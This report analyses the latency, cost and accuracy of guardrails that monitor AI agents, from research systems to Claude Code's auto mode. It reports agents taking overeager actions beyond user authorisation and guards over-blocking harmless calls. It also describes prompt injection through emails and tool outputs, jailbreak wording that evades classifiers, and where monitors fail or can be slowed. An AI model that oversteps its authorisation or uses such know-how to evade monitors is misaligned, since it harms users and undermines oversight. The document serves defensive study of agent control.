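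This is surprising because AgentSentinel judges events after they have happened, so the agent has no obvious reason to wait. The arithmetic suggests that it still waited for nearly every verdict. AgentSentinel thus had the delay of a synchronous check without its main advantage, which is blocking harmful actions before they happen. In 24 of the 340 attacks that Joos and Pradel staged, the full damage occurred even though AgentSentinel killed the process. Although AgentSentinel made more model calls than AgentBouncer, 34% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 11% against AgentBouncer and 99% against the unguarded agent.

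AgentBouncer needs few model calls because almost everything it intercepts is routine. Each task produced an average of 28,167 decisions about system calls and network requests, since even a command that lists a directory opens many files. Fixed rules settled 96.7% of these decisions and stored verdicts another 3.3%, which left 0.03% for the model. Joos and Pradel also replayed their logs with the rules and stored verdicts switched off. The model would have had to make 28,164 decisions per task, which would have cost about $13 and caused 25.5 hours of waiting in a task that takes the unguarded agent one minute.

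Model calls account for only part of AgentBouncer's delay. At 3.3 seconds each, 7.8 decisions take about 26 seconds, but the guardrail added 47. Joos and Pradel attribute the overhead to the model's decisions and don't break it down further. The agent's own model bill hardly changed, so the agent probably didn't do much extra work. Interception is a likelier cause of the other 21 seconds, because each of the 28,000 requests has to pass from the operating system to a separate program and back. Less than a millisecond per request would add up to that. Joos and Pradel suggest using a faster model, but if this explanation is right, even an instant model would remove only a little over half of the overhead.

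The unguarded agent cost just under one cent per task, and AgentBouncer added about a third of a cent. Over 10,000 tasks, the added cost is roughly $36, compared with nearly $350 for AgentSentinel.

PolicyGuard keeps the number of checks low with a simpler rule: it checks only the calls that change something. The agents averaged between 1.2 and 1.6 such calls per conversation, including those the guard blocked. Each check is fairly expensive, though, because a large model reads the policy, a checklist and the conversation. When Kang and colleagues replaced the GPT-5.4 guard with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and kept the agent the same, the cost per trial fell by about 13%. The larger guard therefore probably accounted for at least 13% of the original cost, since replacing it could save no more than it cost to run. With the smaller guard, the agent got 52% of tasks right in all four attempts,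 compared with 58% with the larger guard and 46% with no guard.

### How much the guard writes

Safety Sentry has half as many parameters as Llama Guard 3 but took ten times as long on the same GPU because it generated more output, averaging 78 tokens compared with Llama Guard's three. The earlier latency formula predicts this difference.

Part of Safety Sentry's delay may be avoidable. It writes brief reasoning, then a single token with the decision, and then an explanation for the user. Chen and colleagues point out that the decision is available before the output is finished. A harness could run an approved action at that point and let the explanation arrive later, without weakening the check.

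But a guard that writes almost nothing may be much less accurate. Zheng and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on individual agent actions taken from AgentDojo. They scored each guard with F1, which combines the share of unsafe actions caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 100. Llama Guard scored 26 and StepGuard scored 93. Llama Guard's training is at least as likely a cause of its low score as its short output, because its developers trained it mainly to moderate content. Still, its 0.15-second check is not as good as the slower ones.

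Having a guard write out more reasoning doesn't always improve its decisions. Sun and colleagues tested the untrained version of their 9-billion-parameter guard with and without its extra reasoning mode. Turning the mode on raised refusals of harmful tasks from 97.7% to 98.3%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 37% to 43%. They left the mode off in TRIAD because it made the guard slower and slightly worsened the overall balance between refusing harmful tasks and allowing harmless ones.

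Hardware and serving software seem to matter at least as much as the length of the verdict. StepGuard and Safety Sentry both have about 4 billion parameters, but StepGuard wrote two and a half times as many tokens in well under half the time. Dividing total delay by output length gives about 3 milliseconds per token for StepGuard and 20 for Safety Sentry. These figures are crude because the delay also includes reading the input. Still, Safety Sentry's 78 tokens would take about a quarter of a second at StepGuard's speed, and a StepGuard analysis would take nearly four seconds at Safety Sentry's. Both would have to be tested on the same machine to show that one design is faster.

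Zheng and colleagues did run such a test with two other guards, each with 7 billion parameters. TS-Guard took 916 milliseconds per check and ShieldAgent-THU took 896, about 50% more than StepGuard. Both wrote somewhat longer verdicts and took more time per token, 17% more for ShieldAgent-THU and 35% more for TS-Guard. These increases are smaller than the 75% difference in model size would suggest.

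AgentBouncer takes 3.3 seconds per decision, which looks slow for an allow or deny with one or two sentences of explanation. The delay is probably due to using a general-purpose model with reasoning turned on, because the program has to wait while the model generates reasoning tokens before the visible answer. The input doesn't explain the delay, since it contains only the task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request to be judged.

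### What the agent does after a block

Blocking an action can add more time and computation than the check itself, because the agent has to plan a new action, which then needs its own check. If the original action was harmless, all of this work is wasted.

TRIAD's 6.98 seconds per step include such extra rounds, and Sun and colleagues don't time them separately from the checks. Their tests with planted instructions allow a rough estimate. The guard returned "update" in 1,885 of 12,075 rounds (16%), and one revision was enough in 93% of those cases. If the timed steps had a similar mix, a single check would take about four seconds and replanning would add about one second to the average step. Sun and colleagues don't say whether the timed tasks contained planted instructions. If the tasks contained none, replanning was probably rarer and the check took closer to five seconds. In either case,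 most of TRIAD's overhead comes from writing the analysis, which can run to 512 tokens.

ShieldAgent-THU shows the effect of wrong blocks more clearly. On AgentDojo, a task involved 5.86 checks with this guard, compared with 4.22 under StepGuard, with the same agent and tasks. The guard itself took 5.25 seconds per task, or 12.04% of the total. The rest of the task, meaning the agent's thinking and its tools, therefore took about 38 seconds, compared with 32 under StepGuard. That increase of about six seconds is more than twice the 2.7 seconds of additional checking. Repeated attempts after wrong blocks most likely caused it, since ShieldAgent-THU classified only 42% of safe actions as safe in accuracy tests. The agent also completed fewer tasks, 85% compared with 91%.

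The most extreme case comes from Joos and Pradel, who also had Llama Guard 4 check every tool call. It refused 72% of the harmless calls. The agent's own model bill rose from 0.95 to 2.02 cents per task as it kept trying, and the checks cost another 0.87 cents, so more than half of the added cost was the agent's wasted work. By the retry formula given earlier, a 72% block rate means three and a half attempts for each action that gets through. The waste would have been larger if Joos and Pradel had not stopped each run after 40 cycles. Three-quarters of the runs ended without a proposed fix, and the share of issues solved fell from 71% to 1%.

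Rules can have the same effect, even though they cost almost nothing to run. AgentSpec blocked 26% of harmless tool calls, largely because one rule blocked any command that started the Python interpreter. As a result, the agent's model bill rose by 12%, and it solved 64% of the issues instead of 71%. Measuring only the time taken by the rules would miss both effects.

AgentBouncer avoids most of this because it denies one system call and leaves the rest of the command running. It wrongly denied something in 3.4% of harmless tool calls, but only 0.25% of them failed. In its tests with attacks, most wrong denials blocked access to a file that commands read to look up user names. A command that can't open this file prints a number instead of the name and continues, so the agent doesn't have to replan.

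When a check blocks an entire action, the wording of the refusal may affect how quickly the agent recovers. PolicyGuard's refusals name the missing step, such as the customer's confirmation of a booking. Kang and colleagues compared it with ToolGuard, an earlier system that checks each call's arguments with generated program code and returns a fixed error message. ToolGuard makes no model call when it checks a call, but it lengthened conversations by 3.9 to 5.8 turns, compared with 1.7 to 3.8 for PolicyGuard. With Sonnet as the agent, ToolGuard blocked about 200 calls on tasks that required a change, and PolicyGuard blocked about 90. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to agents retrying blindly after a fixed error message, which fits these counts.

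Some of PolicyGuard's extra turns were necessary, because it blocked calls from agents that had skipped a required step, such as offering insurance. With the guard in place, the share of airline tasks handled correctly in all four attempts rose by 12 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and Gemini and by 6 for Sonnet. Part of the measured overhead in customer service is therefore the time it takes to follow the policy, but the test doesn't separate this from the time lost to mistaken blocks.

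### What the averages leave out

The percentages depend heavily on how fast the agent is. StepGuard's overhead looks small partly because its agent took nearly eight seconds per submitted action, including tool time. The same 0.6-second check would add 16% to the 3.75-second steps in the Safety Sentry test and 32% to the 1.88-second steps in the TRIAD test. Seconds per check and checks per task carry over to a new setting better than a percentage does.

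Most of the tasks were also short. The agents in the StepGuard and Safety Sentry tests submitted about four to six actions per task, and Sun and colleagues stopped theirs after five steps. The SWE-bench tasks were longer, but AgentBouncer's model isn't given the growing transcript. These tests therefore can't measure the rise in reading costs calculated earlier for a check that rereads a transcript of 50 or 100 steps. Checking an agent that works for hours could cost much more than an estimate based on these figures.

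Costs are also hard to compare because AgentBouncer, AgentSentinel and PolicyGuard call commercial models priced per token, while StepGuard, Safety Sentry and TRIAD run on the operator's own GPUs. A GPU reserved for one agent's guard costs the same whether it handles ten checks an hour or a thousand, so the cost per check depends on how heavily the GPU is used.

The timings for StepGuard, Safety Sentry and AgentBouncer are averages, with no figures for the slowest 1% or 5% of calls. In tests by Sun and colleagues, the slowest guarded step took 27.54 seconds, compared with 10.36 for the slowest unguarded one, and the guardrail added at most 24.17 seconds to any step. The longest delays usually occurred when the context was long and the agent had used up its three revisions. The agent reached that limit in about 47 of 12,075 rounds, or roughly one in 250. At that rate, a 50-step task would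 have nearly a one-in-five chance of reaching the limit at least once.

These results don't include the spread of check times, which is required to predict queueing delays with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. An average of 1.57 seconds could mean that every check takes about that long, or that most take one second and a few take thirty. The second case would cause much longer waits on a shared server.

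None of the four teams that timed their checks varied the number of agents sharing a guard. In the Safety Sentry test, each agent would request a check about every 5.3 seconds, and each check would occupy the guard for 1.57 seconds. If the GPU handled one check at a time, three agents would use nearly all its capacity. Batching would let it serve more agents but slow each check, and the published timings don't show by how much. Zheng and colleagues sent 200 requests at once to their guard when they scored its accuracy, but they published no delays from those runs. Their 0.6-second figure comes from the separate AgentDojo test, for which they give neither the GPU nor the number of agents running at once.

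The tests also provide little evidence about deliberate attempts to cause delay. Joos and Pradel timed AgentBouncer during their 340 attacks, and the results were close to those for ordinary tasks, with 8.8 model decisions instead of 7.8 and 74% more time instead of 79%. But the attackers were trying to delete files, steal data or take over the machine, and had nothing to gain from slowing the guard.

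## Tests of cheaper designs

Most of the overhead in these tests came from how often the guardrail called a model and how much the model wrote. Some designs use a fast classifier to settle most cases without calling the language model. Others use a much smaller network or reuse computation that the agent's model has already done. A check can also run while the agent is doing something else.

### Layers in front of a model judge

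In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) run two quick checks before a language-model judge. Both rely on provenance, the source of each value in a proposed action. When an agent proposes a payment, for example, the account number may come from the user's request, the user's contact list or an email from a stranger. An attacker who plants instructions in an email can word them in any way, but the attacker's account number still has to reach the agent through that email.

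The harness records provenance by prompting the agent to state the source of every argument in a tool call and whether it copied, derived or generated the value. The harness removes these notes before the tool runs.

The first layer is a classifier made of 100 small decision trees. Its input is 17 numbers computed from the record, such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources and the number of sensitive values that don't appear in the user's request. The agent may report its sources wrongly, so one of the numbers is computed by checking whether each value appears in the untrusted text the agent has retrieved. The classifier estimates the probability that the action is malicious. It allows the action if the probability is below 0.33, blocks it if the probability is 0.66 or higher, and otherwise passes it to the next layer.

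The second layer looks up recipients, account numbers, file references and similar values in a list compiled from earlier legitimate runs. If the values are known and come from trusted sources, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, it goes to the judge, a 35-billion-parameter model.

The judge receives the user's request, the proposed call, its provenance, a few earlier calls and short excerpts of the untrusted text. It answers four questions in writing before giving a verdict. The judge is needed, for example, when a user asks the agent to pay the bill described in a file and the file contains an account number the system has never encountered. The number may belong to the bill or to an added line telling the agent to use a different account. Its provenance is the same in both cases, so only a check that reads the text can distinguish them.

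Sequeira and colleagues tested the design on 5,380 recorded agent runs in seven settings, including banking, travel and shopping. Attacks had succeeded in 2,081 of the runs.

| Design | Decisions sent to the judge | Average delay per run | Harmless runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on every action | 100% | 2.40 s | 98.0% | 95.4% |
| Learned classifier, list, judge | 3.1% | 0.073 s | 96.4% | 96.8% |
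| Hand-written patterns, list, judge | 31% | 0.74 s | 89.3% | 95.3% |

A judge call took 1.2 seconds on average, and an average run contained two actions to check. Sequeira and colleagues calculated the layered versions' average delay from these figures and the escalation rate, as in the cascade formula given earlier. If escalations are independent, about 94% of runs never wait for the judge, and the rest wait for at least one call. The escalation rate varied from 1% in banking to 15% in shopping, where legitimate values often come from product pages that outsiders wrote.

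On these runs, the learned classifier removed 97% of the delay with little loss of accuracy. The share of harmless runs wrongly blocked rose from 2.0% to 3.6%, while missed attacks fell from 4.6% to 3.2%.

The system did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. Sequeira and colleagues also trained the first two layers on their own collection and tested the system on the original tasks of AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn. It blocked 90.9% of attacks but allowed only 64.4% of harmless runs. Users in those benchmarks typically tell the agent to take all the details from a file or message, so legitimate actions have the kind of provenance that the classifier learned to associate with attacks. If the classifier wrongly blocks an action, the judge cannot reverse the decision.

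Wrong blocks also delay the agent, which these figures exclude because Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs and no agent had to replan. Layering saves about 2.3 seconds per run. If it wrongly blocks 36% of harmless runs and the judge alone would have allowed them all, a delay of 6.5 seconds per blocked run cancels the saving. The agent in the Safety Sentry test would take fewer than two steps in that time.

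### A small encoder that scans tool responses

*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) presents AgentRedGuard, a model with 142 million parameters, less than a twentieth as many as StepGuard or Safety Sentry. It is an encoder, which processes a whole text and outputs a single score without generating tokens. It doesn't need a GPU. On one core of an ordinary Apple processor, it takes about 39 milliseconds per text at the median and 72 at the 95th percentile. Twenty checks would take about 0.8 seconds, compared with 31 for Safety Sentry.

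AgentRedGuard has a narrower task than the guards it beats on speed. It scans what a tool returns, before the agent reads it, for signs of planted instructions. According to Dingeto and Leeney, such attacks share recognisable surface features, including fake audit-log notes, suspicious "vendor-of-record" addresses and links wrapped in harmless-looking text. AgentRedGuard doesn't assess the action the agent then proposes. The branch-deletion case described earlier involved no planted instructions, so there would have been nothing for such a scanner to detect.

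On that task, it caught 99.2% of 133 attacks on four services that Dingeto and Leeney had kept out of its training data. It raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses from simulated agent runs and one on 404 synthetic responses. With only 110 examples from simulated runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2.7%. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 tool responses would have a 42% chance of at least one false alarm.

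Dingeto and Leeney also placed the guard in front of three agents and replayed attacks that had worked at least once without it. Their success rate fell from 86–88% to 10–11%. The attacks were the same with and without the guard, so this test doesn't measure how well the guard would resist an attacker who rewrites the text to get past it. Detection was lower for attacks written by models that hadn't contributed to the training data, at 85.5% for GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

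AgentRedGuard's time per check is limited because it generates no text and processes at most 512 tokens at once. Longer documents must be split into pieces or scanned only in part. The 100,000-token file from the earlier cost example would need 196 pieces, which would take about 7.6 seconds at the median speed. An attacker can still cause delay with long files, but the harness can predict the delay from a file's length before scanning it.

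### Probes that reuse the model's own computation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard conversations rather than single actions. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to give harmful information despite its safeguards, in this case about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. It added 23% to the computation needed and refused 0.38% of production traffic. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), this overhead and refusal rate limited its use.

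Attackers had learned to hide harmful content from the separate classifiers, for example by having the model refer to chemicals as "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues therefore first designed the successor around a single classifier that read the answer together with the prompt. This classifier took 50% more computation than the pair it replaced.

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the main one. It passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together with a newer model and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. The newer main classifier alone accounted for a factor of three, so adding the small classifier contributed less than a factor of two. Most of the remaining cost came from the small classifier, because it processed all the traffic. If it costs a third as much per conversation as the main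 classifier, which processes a tenth of conversations, it accounts for 77% of the total, which matches the share they report.

They then replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. While a model generates text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each of its layers. The probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights and converts the sum into a probability of harm:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

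Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations at token $t$, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A running average over recent tokens prevents one odd word from triggering an alarm. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

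If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier examines the conversation, and the system combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The system needed 3.5% of the computation of the previous generation of classifiers. If that generation added about 23% to the model's own computation, as the original system did, the new one adds about 0.8%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1%.

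Testing showed no sign that this saving weakened protection. People paid to break the system found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the previous generation. The older rate would have produced only about four vulnerabilities in as many attempts, so the difference is too small to show a clear improvement.

Unlike the classifier in Agent-Sentry, the probe can't refuse anything by itself. A false alarm in the first stage adds some computation but doesn't block the user, so developers can set the threshold low enough to catch most attacks. But an attacker who got every conversation escalated would increase the second classifier's work about eighteenfold.

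Using a probe to check an agent's actions would require access to the activations of the agent's model. The model's provider has this access, and so does anyone who runs an open model, but a developer who buys model calls from a provider normally doesn't. The probe would also need to be trained for a different task, such as recognising that a user didn't authorise a deletion. That is quite different from recognising a conversation about nerve agents, and these results don't show that a linear probe can do it. The results are also reported as computation rather than delay, so they can't be compared directly with the seconds per check in the other tests.

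### Running the check alongside the agent

Even a slow check may add no delay if it runs at the same time as other work. OpenAI's toolkit runs checks on the user's input this way by default, with the risk, described earlier, that tools have already run when the verdict arrives.

Pydantic's agent library also offers both modes, but it handles tools differently. According to Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, a parallel input check runs during the model call, and the library starts no tools until the check has finished. If the check takes $g$ seconds and the model call takes $m$, the check adds $g - m$ seconds when it is slower than the model call and no delay otherwise. With the Safety Sentry timings of 1.57 seconds for the check and 3.75 for the model call, it would add no delay. If the check blocks the request after the model has answered, the developer still pays for the answer.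 A parallel check also can't remove a password from the prompt, because the model has already received the original.

This works because a model call changes nothing in the outside world until the harness acts on its output. A check on an action can't start until the agent has proposed the action, so the main thing left to run alongside the check is the action itself. If the action takes $a$ seconds and the check takes $g$, checking first takes $a + g$ in total and running both together takes the longer of the two, so the overlap saves the shorter time.

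Running the check alongside the action saves at most the duration of the shorter one. If sending an email takes 0.2 seconds, overlapping it with a 1.57-second check saves only 0.2 seconds, and the email is sent long before the verdict arrives. Overlapping the check with a twenty-minute build saves the full 1.57 seconds, but nobody would notice that delay in a build that long. The saving is largest as a share of total time when the action and the check take about equally long, and even then it is at most half.

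The overlap is safe only if the harness can hold back or undo the action's effects. For example, it could run a command on a disposable copy of the files and keep the changes only if the check allows them. This doesn't help with a command that sends data to another machine, because discarding the copy doesn't retrieve the data. AgentSentinel had this weakness in Joos and Pradel's tests, where it sometimes killed the process only after the damage was done.

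OpenAI provides tool guardrails that run before every call to a function the developer has defined. They don't apply to the toolkit's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and editing files, or to tools that OpenAI hosts. A developer who wants a synchronous check on each action of an agent that works mainly through the shell would have to add it somewhere else.

### Whether the check should be a language model

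The speed objection to model-based checks is weak for small models, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and layering weakens it further. Besanson calls a check that needs another model call "structurally suspect" both because it adds delay and because it can give different verdicts on the same action. This inconsistency is awkward for a company that has to show a regulator which rule applied and why.

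On this view, a check should test things like value ranges, identity and the source of data. If a check needs natural-language reasoning, Besanson recommends distilling that reasoning beforehand into a deterministic classifier or rule, which always gives the same answer to the same input.

Besanson tested the design in a simulated purchasing task. When its rules were exact, the design let through no violations of hard limits, but that result follows largely from assuming exact rules. The test doesn't show that anyone could write such rules for an agent with open-ended tasks, and Besanson accepts that a rule can miss a whole class of harmful actions.

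The main objection to fixed rules is that they miss dangers that depend on context. Sequeira and colleagues give an example from a test of Progent, a system that restricts which tools an agent may call and with which values. In some tasks, the user wanted to email a colleague named Lily. In others, the user asked only to delete a calendar entry, and an attacker had planted an instruction to email Lily. A list of permitted addresses either includes Lily and lets the attack through or excludes her and breaks the legitimate tasks. On their collection of runs, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of harmless runs. On the original benchmark tasks, it allowed 93.7% of harmless runs, so fixed rules can work when they are written for a limited set of tasks. Sequeira and colleagues wrote some of the policies, and Progent's designers might have written better ones.

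Simple text patterns have a similar problem. Pydantic warns that its email-address detector also matches part of a standard command for downloading code from GitHub, and that redacting the match breaks the command. Dingeto and Leeney write that attackers can evade rules that match known phrases by rewording their text.

The Agent-Sentry results support parts of both positions. The system's first two layers are close to what Besanson recommends because they use data sources and a deterministic classifier. They settled about 97% of decisions and are less exposed to rephrasing than a keyword filter. When Sequeira and colleagues worded the attacks in three different ways, the share blocked stayed between 90.8% and 92.3%.

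It is unclear how much the judge adds, because the figures Sequeira and colleagues report are inconsistent. Without the judge, the first two layers allowed 93.7% of the harmless runs they could decide, while the full system allowed 96.4% of all harmless runs. But only 3.1% of runs were left undecided, so even if the judge got all of those right, the total would rise only to about 94%.

The judge's verdicts varied mainly with its set-up. Sequeira and colleagues set the model to choose its most likely output each time, which removes most of the variation between repeated runs. When they replaced their tuned instructions with a plain, lenient prompt, the judge alone blocked 75.5% of attacks instead of 95.4% and allowed 82.0% of harmless runs instead of 98.0%. An operator who changes the prompt or the model would therefore have to test the check again. This sensitivity to set-up is a good reason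 not to rely on a judge alone, but it doesn't justify excluding one, because the tuned judge wrongly blocked fewer runs than the layered system.

The layered system, despite being deterministic, also wrongly blocked more than a third of the harmless runs in the unfamiliar benchmarks. If a deterministic check wrongly blocks an action, it will probably do so again when the agent retries the action unchanged, so the agent has to find another approach or give up.

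It might be better for the classifier to allow familiar actions but send the ones it would block to the judge, as Anthropic's probe does with suspicious conversations. In the unfamiliar benchmarks, one judge call for each wrongly blocked run would add about 0.43 seconds to the average harmless run, compared with 2.4 seconds for judging everything. But the judge would then also receive the attacks that the classifier now blocks without any model processing the attacker's text.

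## What deployed coding agents show

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model check replaces the user's approval prompts, already works much like the arrangement just suggested. Its fast stage can approve an action, but refusing one requires a second, more careful check. Auto mode is also the best-documented guardrail in wide use, since Anthropic has published its design, some error rates and detailed guidance on failures. OpenAI has published less about the equivalent check in Codex, but enough for a comparison.

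### One command through the decision order

In the branch-deletion case, the agent lists the branches on the server, then proposes a command to delete some of them. According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude Code takes each proposed action through a fixed series of steps, and the first step that applies determines the outcome.

Users and administrators can write permission rules that allow particular commands, deny them or require confirmation. These rules apply before the model check, and a matching rule usually settles the action immediately. For example, one form of "git push" deletes a branch on a server. If the user had earlier allowed every command beginning with "git push", the deletion would run without a model call. Anthropic's configuration guide warns that narrow allow rules can let a destructive argument through in this way, and describes a setting that suspends all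 allow rules for shell commands. Commands that those rules would have allowed then take longer, because each one waits for the classifier (Anthropic's name for the whole model check).

In auto mode, Claude Code always suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that allows any Python command. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic, and many of these rules were that broad. Suspending them stops a wide range of commands from running unchecked, but it also means the model has to check more actions.

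If no rule matches, Claude Code approves reads and approves edits inside the working directory. Listing the branches should pass at this step. Edits to a few protected locations are exceptions, including Git's data folder and the files that run when a shell starts, because they can change what later commands do.

Everything else goes to the classifier, with a few exceptions, so most of the overhead comes from shell commands and network operations, including the branch deletion. Claude Code sometimes combines several decisions into one review. When a command in its sandbox, an enclosure enforced by the operating system, needs to contact outside servers, the classifier reviews the list of servers together with the command. Later connections to those servers don't need another model call. In Code Mode, where the agent writes a program that makes several tool calls, the classifier reviews the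 program once rather than each call inside it.

By default, Claude Code does not send the most drastic deletions, such as erasing the user's home directory, to the classifier. In a terminal, it asks the user instead and denies the command if nobody answers within two minutes. After three unanswered prompts, it denies further deletions of this kind without asking, so an absent user can delay the agent by about six minutes in total.

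### Two stages on one prompt

According to Anthropic's March 2026 description, the one-token stage and the written-reasoning stage both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same prompt except for the final instruction. That instruction was to "err on the side of blocking" in the first stage and to reason carefully in the second.

The saving therefore comes from having the model write less, whereas Agent-Sentry and Anthropic's conversation classifiers use a smaller model. Almost all of the second stage's prompt is cached from the first, so the extra wait is mostly the time the model takes to write its analysis.

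Anthropic tested the stages on three sets of actions: tool calls by its own employees, real "overeager" actions in which the agent went further than the user had authorised, and generated attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
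| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage would flag about 850. The second stage would allow roughly 810 and block the other 40. Nearly all real calls are harmless, so the first stage must escalate close to 8.5% of all calls, and more than nine checks in ten end after one token. A task with 50 checks would need about four written analyses.

That estimate assumes that all 10,000 calls would have reached the classifier, but Anthropic describes them only as actual Claude Code tool calls. If they included file reads that the earlier steps would have approved, the escalation rate among the remaining calls could be higher.

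Anthropic hasn't published the length of the analyses, but the earlier example of 600 tokens at 10 milliseconds each gives a rough estimate of six seconds per analysis. The average delay would be half a second per check, because only flagged actions get an analysis. An attacker who got every action flagged would raise the average to six seconds, about twelve times as much.

The cost would rise less. For a prompt of 20,000 tokens, 19,000 of them already cached, the first stage costs 0.16 cents at the sample prices and caching rates used earlier, and a second stage with a 600-token analysis costs 0.19 cents. When 8.5% of actions are escalated, the second stage adds about 10% to the cost of checking. If every action were escalated, the total cost per check would about double, from 0.18 to 0.35 cents.

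The second stage makes the check usable for long tasks by cutting the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. If errors are independent, this lowers the chance of at least one wrong block in a task with 50 checks from about 99% to about 18%. According to Anthropic, the agent usually needs only one retry after a wrong block.

But the second stage also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first had caught. The final miss rate of 17% is nine of the 52 actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) isn't consent to overwrite the shared history.

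Anthropic also tried giving the classifier the agent's own prose and the tool outputs, but the longer transcript cost more and made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the check in a two-week trial, Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

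Before an action that could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code now also runs a quick Git command itself and shows the classifier the result. The default model for requests that Claude Code itself sends has changed to Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic hasn't published new error rates by stage, so the 8.5% is for the March version.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto contained a denial. With a false-positive rate of 0.4% and an average of about 26 checks per session, roughly the same share of sessions would contain a denial even if every action were harmless. Gusto's figure doesn't separate correct blocks from wrong ones, and its session lengths aren't public.

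### Who pays for the check

Anthropic released auto mode on 24 March as a research preview, available only on its Team plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). It warned that auto mode might have "a small impact on token consumption, cost, and latency", but gave no numbers. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It stopped charging for the classifier's tokens on those plans and on Ultra the same day. Auto mode remained optional for large organisations and customers who pay by the token. Anthropic planned to make it their default within about a month and to stop charging them for the classifier too. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team.

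By November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code on every plan, except for organisations with Anthropic's configuration for American health-data rules, according to Anthropic's documentation. Runs that a script starts and nobody watches also begin in manual mode unless the developer chooses otherwise.

Despite the promise to stop charging, separate classifier calls still count towards the customer's token usage on Enterprise plans, the pay-per-token API and other companies' cloud platforms. But Claude Code increasingly asks Anthropic's server, or the cloud provider's, to review actions as part of the model request that proposes them, so there is no separate call to charge for. If the server doesn't review the session, Claude Code goes back to making separate calls and shows a notice about the charges on accounts that pay for them. One common cause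 is a company's own gateway, a program that relays requests to the model and may remove the part that asks for a review.

Server-side review probably saves time too, since the harness no longer has to send the transcript and wait for a second reply. Anthropic hasn't published how much time this saves, and the check is still synchronous.

When Anthropic pays for the checks, an attacker who lengthens them uses up Anthropic's server capacity instead of raising the customer's bill, so a limit on the customer's spending no longer stops the attack.

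It is less clear what text the server-side check reads. Anthropic's assurance that tool outputs never reach the classifier covers the requests Claude Code itself sends. Those requests include the project's instruction file, which an outsider may have written if the user downloaded the project. Published attacks may or may not work through such routes, depending on the details of each attack.

### No verdict and repeated blocks

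According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code blocks both actions that the classifier judged unsafe and actions that the classifier never judged, but treats the two differently afterwards.

When Claude Code's classifier request fails, the agent receives a message that the check is temporarily unavailable. Anthropic's error guide lists five causes that can appear in the message: rate limits, overload, server errors, timeouts and failed connections. The agent usually tries again after a few seconds, and can meanwhile continue with reading and other work exempt from the check.

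When server-side review returns no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, sometimes after a wait so that the agent doesn't retry at once. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the agent's turn. In an interactive session the user can restart the agent by sending another message, but an unattended run ends with an error. Versions before 2.1.280 denied such actions immediately and never stopped the turn, so an agent could keep proposing actions and using tokens throughout a long outage.

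Some checks fail because of the conversation itself, so retrying doesn't help. For example, a conversation can grow too long for the check to process. Claude Code may be able to shorten it automatically. If it can't, an interactive session may either show the user an ordinary approval prompt or deny the action until somebody shortens the conversation, depending on the kind of review in use.

Claude Code can also deny a safe action because of earlier text in the conversation. When Claude Code sends that text to the classifier, a separate safety filter may refuse the request. Claude Code then has no verdict on the action and denies it. The same text will trigger the filter again, so Anthropic recommends switching to another permission mode or starting a new conversation.

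In Claude Code versions before 2.1.216, an expired access token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action that needed a check until Claude Code refreshed the token.

After three real blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to decide. Approving the action resumes auto mode. In March, Anthropic wrote that an unattended run would end at this point because nobody was there to ask. According to the November documentation, an unattended agent keeps working without running the blocked action.

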